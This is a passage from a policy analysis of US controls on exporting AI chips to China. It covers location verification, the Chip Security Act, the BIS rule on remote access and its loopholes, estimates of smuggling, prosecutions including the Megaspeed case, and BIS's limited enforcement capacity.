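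How well this works depends on geography. A landmark in Singapore is about 30 km from the data centers in Johor and almost 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. Chips in Johor should reply within a few milliseconds, and even at 300 km per millisecond, a reply within 12 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. Ordinary network delays could make a chip that really is in Hanoi miss that limit. Adding landmarks in other cities helps, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

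The bound doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Johor over the internet while the chip passes every check. The check also wouldn't detect a sale to a front company across the street. If a chip stops responding, it might be in China, but it could also be broken, in storage or behind a new firewall. Some secure data centers have no internet connection, so officials would have to check them in another way.

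The most serious attack is copying the key. Someone who extracts it can have an ordinary computer in Malaysia answer the challenges while the chip is used in China. Extracting a key takes skill and equipment, and if every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to repeat the work for each one. A flaw in the software that protects the keys would be worse, because it could expose thousands of them at once.

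### Tests, Nvidia's software and the objections to tracking

In 2006 Bamba Gueye and colleagues located ordinary internet computers by estimating distances from network delays, and reported typical errors of under 25 km in western Europe and under 100 km in the United States. They calibrated their estimates to normal network conditions, and no one was trying to deceive them. Their results are good evidence that the method can identify which country a chip is in when its operator cooperates, but weak evidence of how well it would work against smugglers.

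Nvidia has built its own software that customers can use to monitor their chips. It demonstrated the software privately in 2025 and confirmed that December that it would offer it to customers as an option. According to Reuters, the software can estimate which country a chip is in, partly from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. Because installation is optional, a customer that wants to hide its chips can decline it.

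Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, was much more doubtful about a legal requirement, and in March 2026 it called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says that Nvidia's engineers and other representatives reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Foster, adds that they never put it in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. This is one side's account, but Nvidia's own software makes it believable. The association's objection that the mandates are untested is stronger, since a tool for willing customers hasn't had to withstand hostile ones.

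Nvidia objects most strongly to functions that would let someone shut a chip down remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch or secret access would give hackers and hostile governments a way to attack the systems that depend on its chips. He distinguished these from optional software that the user controls. His argument is strong against a kill switch, because an attacker who gained control of it could shut down computers in hospitals and banks as well as those used by smugglers. It applies less to a location check, which only has to sign a number. But a location check must be compulsory to catch smugglers, and any compulsory software adds some risk of new flaws.

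The Chinese government treats tracking and shut-off functions as one threat. When its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and demanded an explanation of alleged "backdoor" risks. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, Beijing condemned the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, calling such curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese officials have an interest in criticizing American chips while Huawei expands, but buyers elsewhere may also dislike equipment that reports to a foreign company.

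### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025. It would have required chipmakers to add location technology to their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A version submitted to the House Rules Committee (2025) that August still called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser text on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

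The text that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defense bill in June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), requires a "chip security mechanism" for AI data center chips that go abroad. The mechanism has to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but it need not be in the chip. The Secretary of Commerce could choose among several kinds:

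- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another reliable body that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks using landmark servers

The Secretary could also vary the mechanism by region and company. Commerce might require location checks from a Malaysian operator but accept a signed statement from Microsoft for a data center nearby. This would allow for differences in risk, but it also means Congress could pass the bill without any chip ever having to verify its location by responding to a landmark server.

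Huizenga also says that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing (software that stops a chip from working outside a set area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. This is narrower than a ban, because it doesn't take away any power the Secretary may have under other laws to require these measures.

The bill's provision on records may be its most useful. BIS could keep a register of exported chips with their locations and current users, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. An officer visiting a warehouse could then look up where each chip was supposed to be. The final rule could also require companies to tell BIS if a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip is in an allowed place after a reasonable time for repairs.

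Supporters argue that better checks would let BIS approve more exports, because it could stop treating every buyer in a risky country as a suspect. Under the June text, Commerce's report to Congress would include any recommendations for relaxing controls on chips with security mechanisms. Perlo's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026) reports that companies that track sensitive shipments also back the bill. They would presumably gain business from it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the federal government about $12 million through 2031.

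Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other powers couldn't deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

The bill is close to becoming law. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to include it in the annual defense bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described his approval as the last one needed and noted that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The negotiated text, released on December 8, includes all three measures. As of December 9, it was before the House Rules Committee and neither chamber had held its final vote,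 according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days, although leaders might tie the defense bill to a temporary spending measure, which could complicate the vote.

If the final text keeps the June deadlines and President Trump signs it in December, Commerce will have to report on possible mechanisms by July 2027, propose regulations by September and have the requirement in force by December. Commerce could take until the end of 2028 to assess improvements, then two more years to require them. Rehman objects that the 2025 version had shorter deadlines. Commerce could move faster. Chips exported before the requirement takes effect might never need a mechanism, unless someone later re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country.

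## Chinese companies renting chips abroad

Location checks can't detect remote access, which is the use of chips over a network without taking delivery of them. US rules generally allowed remote access until November 2026. A Chinese company needed a license to buy H100s for its own data center in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

### Why renting was legal

The EAR control exports, and BIS has traditionally applied them to things that move, such as a chip shipped across a border or software that someone downloads. When a Shanghai company rents a chip in Osaka, the chip stays in Osaka while the company sends in its data and collects the results.

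Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarizes three advisory opinions in which BIS set out this position. In 2009 BIS told cloud providers that they were not the exporter when a customer used their computers to create controlled technology and then downloaded it. In 2011 it added that they did not need licenses for foreign IT staff who could see such data. In 2014 it said that letting customers use a program online was not an export of the program. The law firm cautions that BIS wrote each opinion about particular facts and did not intend them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

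The rules did set one narrow limit. In May 2025 BIS warned that an exporter might need a license if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese companies, and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training remained legal.

One security argument for continuing to allow rentals was that a data center operator can cut off a tenant in minutes, while BIS can't easily recover a chip it has let a Chinese company buy. But if the tenant has already trained a model and downloaded its weights, it keeps the model after losing access to the chips.

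### What Chinese companies have run abroad

No government publishes a total for the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The best figures come from newspaper reports on individual deals:

- In March 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives of training data. Their company had rented about 300 servers there, or some 2,400 Nvidia chips at the usual eight to a server.
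- The *Journal* later reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips that an Indonesian telecom company had bought for a data center in Jakarta.
- The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Tencent had secured most of a site in Osaka with about 15,000 B200s, owned by the Japanese company Datasection.
- In March 2026 the *Journal* described a plan for ByteDance to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a cloud company called Aolani.

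Together these deals total about 56,000 chips, though the largest was still only planned when the *Journal* reported it. Reporters have surely missed others. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for chip diversion, also supplied Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

The *Financial Times* reported in January 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about $6.8 billion abroad that year, largely to train models on Nvidia chips, although ByteDance disputed the report. At the costs worked out earlier for a complete site, that budget would pay for roughly 60,000 GB300s.

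The same newspaper reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models, Qwen and Doubao, in Southeast Asia. DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China. Chinese limits on exporting personal data also kept some work in the country, such as adapting a model to a local customer's records.

### How the new control works

Section 744.24, which the November 2026 rule added to the EAR, requires a license for chips going to a data center that will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. It does not make renting chips an export.

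Suppose a Japanese operator orders 2,000 B200s for a site in Osaka. Not every shipment of these chips to Japan needs a license, so whether the seller needs one depends on who will use them. It does if it has "knowledge", when it ships, that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that meet the headquarters test. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so a seller that has seen Tencent named as the main tenant in the operator's business plan can't claim ignorance just because the contract is unsigned.

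The headquarters test is the same as for sales, so a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security also applies the requirement to "direct or indirect access", so the operator can't avoid it by renting to a reseller while knowing the computing power will go to Tencent.

Suppose the operator first rents 300 of its chips to a Shanghai company. That is 10.8 million TPP, so the seller needs no license. A year later the tenant wants 100 more, which would bring the total to 14.4 million TPP. The operator needs a license before it agrees, even though no chip will move, because the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in either the user or the use of an item within a foreign country. Morrison Foerster adds that the control applies to whoever holds the chips, whether or not they took part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made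 server doesn't avoid the control, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content doesn't apply.

Agencies review applications case by case. Under the January 2026 policy, a Chinese company seeking to buy the chips for its own data center in Malaysia faced a presumption of denial, so on paper it has a better chance of renting them. One possible justification is that a tenant's access can be cut off.

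Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license. Those that don't get one "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen that threat because an operator that continues an old contract has not changed the use of its chips, so there is no obvious transfer to license.

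Ordinary license review can take 90 days, not counting steps that pause the review period, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not have an answer in time.

### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold equals about 758 H100s, 333 B200s or 200 GB300s, which fit in less than three racks. The GB300 count is based on Nvidia's published 4-bit speed, which gives each chip a TPP of about 60,000.

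| Cluster | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 training, 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwells | 83 million | 7 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B training, 2024 | Up to 16,000 H100s | 253 million | 21 |
| Tencent, Osaka | About 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | About 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |
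| xAI's Colossus, 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1.6 billion | 132 |

(The Jakarta figure assumes that each chip scores the same as a B200.)

All three Chinese rentals in the table are well over the threshold. American companies now build gigawatt sites that can hold over a thousand times that amount. Nobody could train a competitive model on 758 H100s in a reasonable time.

The threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at once, not how long the customer can use it, so a smaller cluster is still useful to a customer who can wait. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. A cluster of 758 H100s could do that in about 153 days. V3 is two years old and far behind the best current models, but it was among the best open-weight models when it came out.

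The threshold also leaves out chips that aren't classified under 3A090 or 4A090. An operator in Osaka could in principle rent thousands of H20s, which run trained models well, to Chinese companies without a license under section 744.24.

### Three hard cases

BIS adds up the computing power at one data center or across linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company split its demand by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, each operator would provide 11.1 million TPP, just under the threshold, while the customer would have 111 million in all.

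The customer could use the ten sites to answer users or run separate experiments without connecting them. If it trained one model across them, with a method such as DiLoCo that exchanges updates only occasionally, BIS could argue that the customer had linked them. But each operator might not know about the other nine. Counting each customer's total would close this gap only if operators reported their Chinese tenants to BIS, which could then add up the contracts.

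A Singapore developer might be 70 percent owned by its local founders and 30 percent by Alibaba. Its headquarters and ultimate parent are both in Singapore, so the test, read literally, allows the operator to rent to it freely. However, in its summary of the rule, BIS expects operators to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by Chinese persons. Alibaba's stake is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it isn't enough by itself to require a license.

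If Alibaba appoints most of the board, it may be the parent in substance despite its small stake. If the developer is training a model on Alibaba's behalf, the computing power is "for" Alibaba regardless of who owns the shares. A startup that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore but leaves its engineers behind is harder to cover, because the test depends on where the company is based, not where its staff work.

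BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because it does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption depends on how the chips are used, not on the type of chip or customer. ByteDance could therefore rent 20,000 B200s to choose videos for its users, but it would lose the exemption for any it used to train a chatbot. Using only 334 of them for that training would put it over the threshold.

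The operator would find that hard to notice. Going by TPP, the whole cluster could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about two and a half days, ignoring the inefficiency of spreading it over so many chips. Older recommenders were easier to tell apart from language models because they spent much of their time looking up entries in huge tables. But OneRec, a newer design that the Chinese video company Kuaishou published in 2025, generates recommendations with the same basic kind of network as a language model. An operator could watch for long periods of synchronized traffic between thousands of chips, but training a large recommender may produce them too. Inspecting the tenant's software would give better evidence, if the tenant agreed to allow it in the contract.

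### Objections from lawyers and cloud companies

Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of aggregation to be the key issues for companies to raise with BIS. It suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest. That would simplify the counting, but it would leave expensive chips idle whenever demand from one group fell. Avoiding such idle capacity is a major reason to run a cloud.

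It is also unclear whether to count Chinese tenants at one site separately or together. BIS's explanation refers to access for "an entity", but its summary refers to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s, each is well below the threshold but their combined total exceeds it, so a cautious operator would add them up.

The most consequential complaint is about BIS's assertion in the rule on the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls the assertion "significant but contestable." If supplying those data centers already required a license, the suppliers could face penalties for sales they thought were legal.

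In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the older license requirement as covering chips "for" Chinese-headquartered entities. If a Japanese company buys 15,000 chips to fill a single contract with Tencent, BIS could argue that the chips are "for" Tencent, even though Tencent never owns them.

Operators can answer that BIS had told them for years that providing computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that US export controls did not bar such access before November. BIS calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls", and an extension would hardly be necessary if the old rules already covered everything. The operators' case is strong for an ordinary cloud that rents to many customers, but weaker for a data center that a Chinese tenant designed, financed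 and occupies alone, because that arrangement differs from ownership mainly in legal form.

### The case that the rule is too weak

John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House select committee on China, welcomed the rule as "an important step" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Much of the argument for going further was made before the rule and concerns the law behind it. In December 2025, Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican, complained that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone remotely trains a model on American chips (Senator McCormick's office, 2025).

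Section 744.24 avoids that problem by licensing the chips instead of the access, but this leaves a large gap. If a chip never leaves the United States, there is no export or foreign transfer for BIS to license. A Chinese company can rent 10,000 B200s from a data center in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, while the same contract in Osaka would need a license. US authorities can supervise an American operator more easily, but that doesn't prevent the tenant from downloading a model.

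Supporters of stricter limits can also cite the split orders, the recommender exemption and the five-month training run. The training run matters least for now, because a developer that needs five months to match a two-year-old model is not catching up. Split orders are more serious, since ten contracts can supply enough chips for a lot of research. A lower threshold would not stop customers from splitting orders, and it would make operators investigate many more small customers.

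### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the authority that McCormick says it lacks by adding remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act covers, alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. According to Latham & Watkins, the House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, over a network and from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The definition would include the use of chips located in the United States, for example in Virginia.

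The bill would not ban anything itself, because BIS would still have to choose the items, customers and license policy. BIS could cover much more than AI chips. The Senate version names some uses of concern, including training models that can help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out offensive cyber operations. The think tank IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

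Supporters want the cloud to follow the same rules as physical shipments, as the advocacy group FDD Action argues in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). An analysis on the legal news site Mondaq warned that the change could seriously disrupt cloud companies, which have built their compliance systems over nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export. That burden is real, but the November rule has already imposed part of it on operators abroad.

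The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version on January 12, 2026, by 369 to 22. McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden had introduced the Senate bill the month before, and in March it was still in the Banking Committee. The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS issued its rule in November. In December, the Banking Committee's chairman cleared three chip bills for the annual defense bill, but this bill was not among them. It will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

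A company challenging section 744.24 could quote McCormick's claim that BIS lacks this authority. The challenge would probably fail where an exporter ships new chips, because BIS has long restricted exports based on their intended use. It would have a better chance where an operator only signs a new tenant, although the EAR's definition of a transfer still favors BIS.

### What BIS has yet to settle

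Companies and governments can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, but it applies in the meantime. They are likely to comment on the threshold, how BIS adds up sites and tenants, how an operator should prove that a cluster runs only recommender systems, and how much Chinese ownership or control should make a customer count as Chinese.

BIS has no deadline for responding to comments. Existing providers must get their licenses by February 17, four weeks after comments close, so many will have to decide which customers to keep before they know whether the bureau will change the rule.

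## Smuggling and the agency that must stop it

The November 2026 limits on renting may push some Chinese companies toward smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that Chinese law doesn't forbid trade in chips that the United States restricts, so sellers inside China run little legal risk. BIS therefore has to stop the chips before they reach China, often in countries where its officers have no police powers.

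### How chips leave the legal supply chain

Most of the large cases begin with a sale that looks legal. A server maker sells to a company in Southeast Asia that says it will use the equipment itself, and the paperwork is in order if that is true. Indictments and official statements describe several ways in which it may be false:

- The buyer is a front company with no data center of its own, and brokers send the servers on to customers in China.
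- The buyer runs a real data center but orders more than it installs and resells the rest.
- A company in the United States buys the chips for supposed domestic use, which needs no license, and exports them under a false description.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Epoch AI lists the two schemes in that case as involving about 15,600 H100s, worth $390 million.

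Chips are also traded in small quantities. Epoch AI's records include a college student with six chips, and sellers told *The New York Times* in 2024 of orders for 200 or 300 at a time. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The number is tiny, but it comes from the buyers' own contracts, which are unusually good evidence of where chips end up.

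Nvidia has changed its account of chip smuggling. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that dealers had sold $1 billion of restricted chips in China within a few months. Nvidia replied that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he said the diversion happens after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer manufacturers. He said of the final users, "obviously they're not my customers."

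### How many chips have reached China

In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an influential estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The estimate ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a middle figure of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote the paper, multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

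CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for servers averaged around 1,200 chips and those for cards around 400. That implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the data was "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers can advertise chips they don't have or that another seller has also listed.

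Epoch AI's estimate of April 2026 is the newest full one. It covers chips smuggled through the end of 2025 and converts them to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed. The median is 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's compute, and the 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In physical chips the numbers are lower, because many of the smuggled chips are Blackwells:

| Estimate | Period | Median number of chips | 90 percent range |
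|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1.0 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for half of its model.

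The other half starts from indictments and news reports. Epoch AI added up every publicly alleged case and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then had to guess how many of those chips reached China and what share of all smuggling had come to light. If half of the alleged chips arrived, the count is 141,000. The true total would then be about 176,000 if investigators and reporters have found 80 percent of the smuggling, 564,000 if they have found 25 percent, and 1.4 million if they have found 10 percent. The actual rate is unknown. Epoch AI's middle guess of about 25 percent draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be easier or harder to detect than chip smuggling.

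Counting sellers gives only a rough estimate of how many chips are smuggled. For 2025, Epoch AI allowed for 20 to 200 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year for most of that time. Multiplying the low ends gives about 4,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 2.4 million. The extremes are unlikely to occur together, but the uncertainty in both figures explains why the range is still so wide after two years of reporting.

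Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a September 2026 finding that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $35,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 90,000 chips. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. Importing countries usually record where goods were made and exporting countries where they were sent, so servers built in Malaysia and shipped legally through Hong Kong can produce the same kind of gap.

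### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

By November 2026, US prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments (2026).

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two others with diverting servers to China through an unnamed Southeast Asian company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). The indictment values the servers at $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China in the spring of 2025, and more generally that most of the servers the Southeast Asian company ordered for the defendants went there.

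Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which opened an internal investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena.

In a smaller case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said he and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI used the plea agreement to count 1,776 chips that reached China. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $53 million, a third of the Justice Department's figure. The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

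In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people in connection with 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, that allegedly went to China through a company registered as a real estate business. Agents stopped two later shipments of H100s and H200s.

Courts have yet to test most of this evidence. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations account for 89 percent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. Liaw denies the charges in the Supermicro case, and nobody has announced charges in the Megaspeed case. Hsu's plea covers well under 1 percent of the total.

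### The Megaspeed case

Rentals to Chinese customers by Megaspeed, a Singapore company, were generally legal before November 2026. Some of its chips are suspected of having physically gone to China as well.

The main public evidence is a discrepancy that Bloomberg reported in late 2025. Megaspeed had imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion since 2023, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, on their way to a site or installed somewhere Nvidia had not looked. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for the possibility that none of them were diverted.

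The joint statement of November 17, 2026, gives the official account. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments did not disclose what the inspection found.

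Singapore asked Washington for help in September 2025 and later said it had received "limited information or assistance", according to a *Washington Post* report summarized in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). As of December 1, the tracker listed no public charges.

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, with a license requirement for every item under the EAR and a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to a CNBC report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026), the company said that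 Huang had left in August 2025, called the reports about its business "not supported by verifiable evidence", and said it had hired outside lawyers to investigate them.

The 17 months between the inspection and the listing are the hardest part to explain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments urged Commerce for months to act. According to *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026), former BIS official Stephen Wilcox said Megaspeed belonged on the list from the start of the investigation. Megaspeed and Nvidia both knew about the investigation once agents had inspected Megaspeed, which weakens the possible defense that a public listing would have warned suspects and could have spoiled a criminal case. Other suppliers had no warning and could have gone on selling to Megaspeed in good faith.

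Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 after reports of an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. No public court filing supports that suspicion. After senior US officials gave the board their views, Nvidia reinstated him on November 23 and said his return posed no national security risk. Its independent directors are continuing their own investigation. The company has also set up a board committee on export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer.

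The relationship matters for export controls only if it affected what Nvidia sold to Megaspeed or how officials handled the case. Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

*The New York Times* reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, wrote to BIS investigators in August 2025 and indicated that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had authorized the approach. A Commerce official denied that Kessler had explicitly authorized it beforehand and said he told the investigators to proceed "strictly by the book". Teter told two House committees that he had wanted to find out what was happening and offer information after Singaporean authorities questioned Alice Huang, and that he did not believe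 he had tried to influence the listing decision either way.

Congress wants documents and witnesses from both Nvidia and the Commerce Department. At the December 3 hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Another Republican senator has asked for the letters in which Commerce may have warned Nvidia, which would test the company's defense that it didn't know (Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Representatives Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, both Democrats, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether Nvidia had received nonpublic information about the investigation and whether BIS had suspended its work. Lutnick is due to testify on December 17, and the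 Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS had a budget of $235 million in fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq. About half of that, $122 million, pays for its enforcement unit, which has 299 positions and investigates violations involving every kind of controlled good. The Supermicro indictment alone concerns servers worth 20 times the unit's annual budget.

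BIS has quickly increased its staff abroad from a very low base. In June 2025, it had 12 export control officers in other countries and wanted 30, Axios (2025) reported. By July 2026, it had 25 enforcement officials overseas, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in his statement, *FY27 BIS Budget*. He said his enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

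Officers abroad spend much of their time on end-use checks, which include pre-license checks and post-shipment verifications. BIS reported about 1,500 of them in fiscal 2023, a record at the time, and Kessler gave no newer total in July. The 2023 checks covered goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts.

Licensing has slowed. According to a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, the average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. BIS also processed 20 percent fewer applications than in earlier years. The delay mostly hurts honest companies, since a smuggler who lies about the buyer often doesn't apply for a license.

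Some of BIS's problems are managerial. In 2025 GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce and had last done bureau-wide planning in 2016, years before the AI chip controls. GAO also found that the other agencies reviewing a license application could not easily see all the relevant information, because BIS keeps it in separate systems.

Rising fines appear to be the bureau's greatest success, though measuring from 2024 exaggerates the increase. Kessler said that fines rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that administrative penalties in 2026 had already doubled the 2025 amount by July. In April 2023, however, BIS had fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei, nearly as much as all the fines in 2025.

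A few large settlements also make up most of the recent totals. The law firm Sheppard Mullin counts over $258 million in civil penalties in the first half of fiscal 2026, almost all from a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment. Kessler's other examples were Cadence, which paid $95 million over chip design software, and Bosch, which paid $36 million over microelectronics and automotive software. None of the three cases involved AI chips. The settlements may still make large companies more careful, but BIS could collect little from a front company that exists only to receive servers.

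### Could BIS have checked buyers worldwide?

The March 2026 draft would have required a license for almost every AI chip export. The licensing workload would depend on how many chips a typical order contains. Epoch AI says that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so the whole stock was about 22 million. If a year's exports came to a quarter of that, they would total roughly 5.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.4 million B200s.

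At two checks a week for 46 weeks a year, one officer could complete 92 checks and 25 officers could complete 2,300. The table is based on the assumptions that officers do no other work and make one visit before each license is issued and one after delivery.

| | Average order of 1,000 chips | Average order of 200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses a year | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| Checks needed | 4,800 | 24,000 |
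| Share that 25 officers could make | 48 percent | 10 percent |
| Share that 65 officers could make | More than 100 percent | 25 percent |

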